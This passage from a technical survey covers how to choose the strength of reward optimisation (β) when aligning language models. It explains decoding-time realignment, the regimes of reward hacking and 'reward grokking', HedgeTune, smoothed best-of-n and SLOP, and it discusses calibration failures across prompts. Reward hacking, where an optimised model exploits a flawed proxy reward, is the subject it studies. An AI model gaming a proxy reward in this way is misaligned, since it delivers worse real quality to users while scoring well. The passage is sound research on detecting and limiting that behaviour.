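The methods above need several samples for every answer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from a model q that has already been trained at some β and mix it with its reference p. If q has reached its target, then for any weight w

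p(y)^(1−w) · q(y)^w ∝ p(y) · exp( w·r(y)/β )

This is the target at a temperature of β/w. A model trained at β = 0.1 can imitate a temperature of 0.2 with w = 0.5, and 0.05 with w = 2. The formula doesn't include the reward explicitly because the ratio between the two models already contains it.

In practice, the method mixes the models token by token, averaging their raw scores for each possible next token with weights w and 1 − w. This is exact for single-token answers but approximate for longer ones, because each token's probability then depends on the soft value of what may follow, and the mixture uses the soft values for the old temperature.

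For example, suppose an answer can open in two equally likely ways. The safe opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, while the risky one leads to a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise. A model trained at β = 1 produces the safe opening more often. The exact target at β = 0.1 produces the risky opening 94% of the time, because it also favours continuations that earn a reward of 1. Mixing with w = 10 produces the risky opening only 3% of the time.

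Liu and colleagues found much better agreement than this. They trained a model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1, imitated values from 0.01 to 0.2, and retrained the model at each value. A larger language model judged the summaries. The imitated and retrained models had similar win rates, even at w = 10. Both sets of results showed that 0.1 was too high for this task.

They also looked at individual answers from other models. When a user asked how to make a fake credit card, a chat model gave instructions at w = 0 and refused at w = 1. At w = 10 it still refused, but its text began to break down. Another model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented content when w was close to zero, did well at w = 2, and copied the arguments word for word at w = 5.

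Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. Averaging the models' weights avoids this but performs worse. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using the mixture to find promising values, then retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to reproduce the mixture, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) tries to adjust the strength within one model without retraining.

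### Where does the true reward turn down?

Being able to vary the sharpness cheaply is useful only with a rule for choosing it. Khalaf and colleagues studied how the mean true reward changes as n, μ or 1/β increases. According to their main theorem, it either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, which leaves four possibilities:

| Regime | True reward at first | True reward later |
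|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

The theorem assumes that proxy rewards are percentiles and that greater sharpness always shifts probability towards higher ones. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking and for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, its mean is

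0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

In one example, the average true reward under best-of-n falls from 0.59 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 3, rises to 0.71 at n = 25 and then falls towards zero. The curve is guaranteed to have a single turning point if the average true reward rises with the proxy reward's percentile up to some point and falls after it, or the reverse. A proxy that is reliable except at the very top meets this condition. When the condition fails, a developer who stops searching at the first downturn may miss a better setting, so plotting the whole curve is safer.

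Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and solves for the setting at which the slope of the mean true reward is zero. For the target distribution, the slope has a simple form. Differentiating the mean true value with respect to 1/β gives the covariance between true value and proxy reward under the target:

d E[v] / d(1/β) = Cov(v, r)

If, among the answers the target produces, those with higher proxy rewards still tend to be better, β should be lower. If they tend to be worse, β should be higher. In the exploit example, the covariance between proxy reward and true quality is 0.07 at β = 1, about zero at β = 0.8 and −0.31 at β = 0.5, which correctly places the peak in average quality near β = 0.8.

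A developer can compute this without training by scoring answers from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). But at low temperatures, a few high-reward answers get nearly all the weight, as also happens when training jumps straight to a sharp target. Sharp targets therefore require true scores for answers from a model sharper than the reference, such as one of Liu and colleagues' mixtures.

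Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 responses to one prompt. Their proxy was accurate except among the responses it scored highest, where they made higher scores correspond to lower true quality. When this flaw affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning any of the three sampling methods kept it near its peak. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the unmodified reference performed best.

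*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models of different quality. A one-billion-parameter language model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and a separate model judged how harmless the answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and a moderate temperature reduced the decline.

Their bound on lost reward explains why an intermediate β can be best. One term grows as the reward model's error rises or β falls. The other, β log C, grows with β, where 1/C is the probability that the reference model gives to the best answers. But the bound is too loose to determine the best β. For example, if the best answers and the answers the reward model scores highest each appear once in 1,000 attempts from the reference model, the error term stays below 1, the full range of the reward, only when the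 typical error is below about 0.016.

### Fitting the reference and the reward together

HedgeTune adjusts only the weight on the reward. Wang and colleagues also fit the exponent on the reference, using a small set of examples with true scores. Their method, SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), can also combine several models. It samples answers from the reference, computes each one's probability of being selected under the current weights, and adjusts the weights to raise the mean true score.

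The first experiment used a model that answers science questions about images and an artificial reward with adjustable accuracy. The weights were fitted on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. When the reward was highly accurate, the fitted exponent on the reference was close to zero. At middling accuracy, the reference got more weight. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing on this test, its weight became negative. A reward that bad is informative because the answer it scores highest is probably wrong. With the reference exponent fixed at 1 and negative weights forbidden, as in HedgeTune, the fitted 1/β fell to zero, so the reward had no effect.

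In a second experiment, four language models scored each other's answers to GSM8K problems by likelihood. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119. The table shows accuracy when the system picks the answer with the highest combined score. The last column is the weight on Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four.

| Reference model | One sample | Best of the best-of-n baselines | SLOP | Weight on Phi-3.5 |
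|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 8.8 |

The fitted weights helped most when the reference model was weak. They also differed greatly between reference models, even though the task and the four scorers stayed the same, so a developer who replaces the reference model has to refit them.

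When the true score is simply right or wrong, the best weights can be infinite, because any randomness in the choice lowers accuracy. A penalty on large weights prevents this, but the fitted temperature then depends partly on the size of the penalty. Such an experiment gives a more reliable estimate of how much to trust each score relative to the others than of β.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the relative weights of Gaussian scores when there are two possible answers. If the errors are independent, each score's weight is proportional to its average lead for the correct answer divided by its variance. This extends the shrinkage rule to several scores, since doubling a score's variance halves its weight. On GSM8K, weights from a version of the formula that allows for correlated errors performed within about a point of the fitted weights for two of the references. For Gemma-3-1B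 they did no better than a single sample, probably because the formula is unstable when the scores are strongly correlated.

### Does a fitted value carry over to other prompts?

All the methods that locate the best setting need some access to true reward. This includes the scaling law, because its constant and p would have to come from an experiment with true scores. In most of the experiments above, another model provided these scores in place of people. This is practical because an accurate judge that is too slow for training can still score a few thousand answers. But if the judge shares a flaw with the proxy, such as a preference for long answers, the covariance between their scores stays positive while real quality falls, and the measured β is too low.

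A single fitted β is also a compromise between prompts. Suppose C is the best answer on half of all prompts, with a true value of 2, and an exploit on the other half, with a true value of −2. If the proxy rewards are the same as before, the average true value is highest at β = 0.47.

| β | Prompts where C is the best answer | Prompts where C is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference) | 0.31 | 0.27 |
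| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| toward 0 | 2 | −2 |

The compromise β does no better than the reference on the second kind of prompt, so it has no benefit if users later send mostly such prompts. A calibration set without any of them would favour a β close to zero, which would give the worst possible result on the prompts it left out.

The published tests provide little evidence about this risk. Wang and colleagues used new questions from the same benchmark as the calibration set, and Aouad and colleagues took their training and test prompts from the same collection of user requests. Good results in these tests show that a few hundred examples can be enough for similar prompts, but they don't show that the value suits a different kind of user or subject.

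Small calibration sets also miss rare failures. If the reference produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 200 contains none 82% of the time. β is then fitted only to the common answers, although a sharp target could make the exploit common. Also scoring some answers from the trained model gives a better chance of finding the exploit.
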